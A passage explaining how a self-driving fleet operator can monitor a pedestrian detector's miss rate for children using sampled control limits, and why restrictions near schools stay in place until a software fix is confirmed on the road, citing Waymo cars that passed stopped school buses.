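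After release, the developer can keep checking the detector's log against random samples of the fleet's video, and it should decide beforehand what result would trigger action. Suppose the expected miss rate for children is 8%, and the developer will act if the sample's rate is more than two standard errors above that. In a monthly sample of 500 children, this limit is about 10.4%, or 52 misses. If the true rate returned to 15%, the sample would almost certainly exceed the limit. With only 50 children, the limit would be 15.7%, and a return to 15% would go unnoticed about half the time. A company with small samples should therefore combine several months, though it will then detect problems later.

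This monitoring needs to continue after a company announces a repair. Some Waymo cars still passed stopped school buses after the company said it had fully installed a software fix. A fleet operator should keep the previous restriction, such as a lower speed near schools, until it has confirmed on the road that the new software works. If misses later exceed the limit, it can restore the restriction that day while engineers look for the cause.
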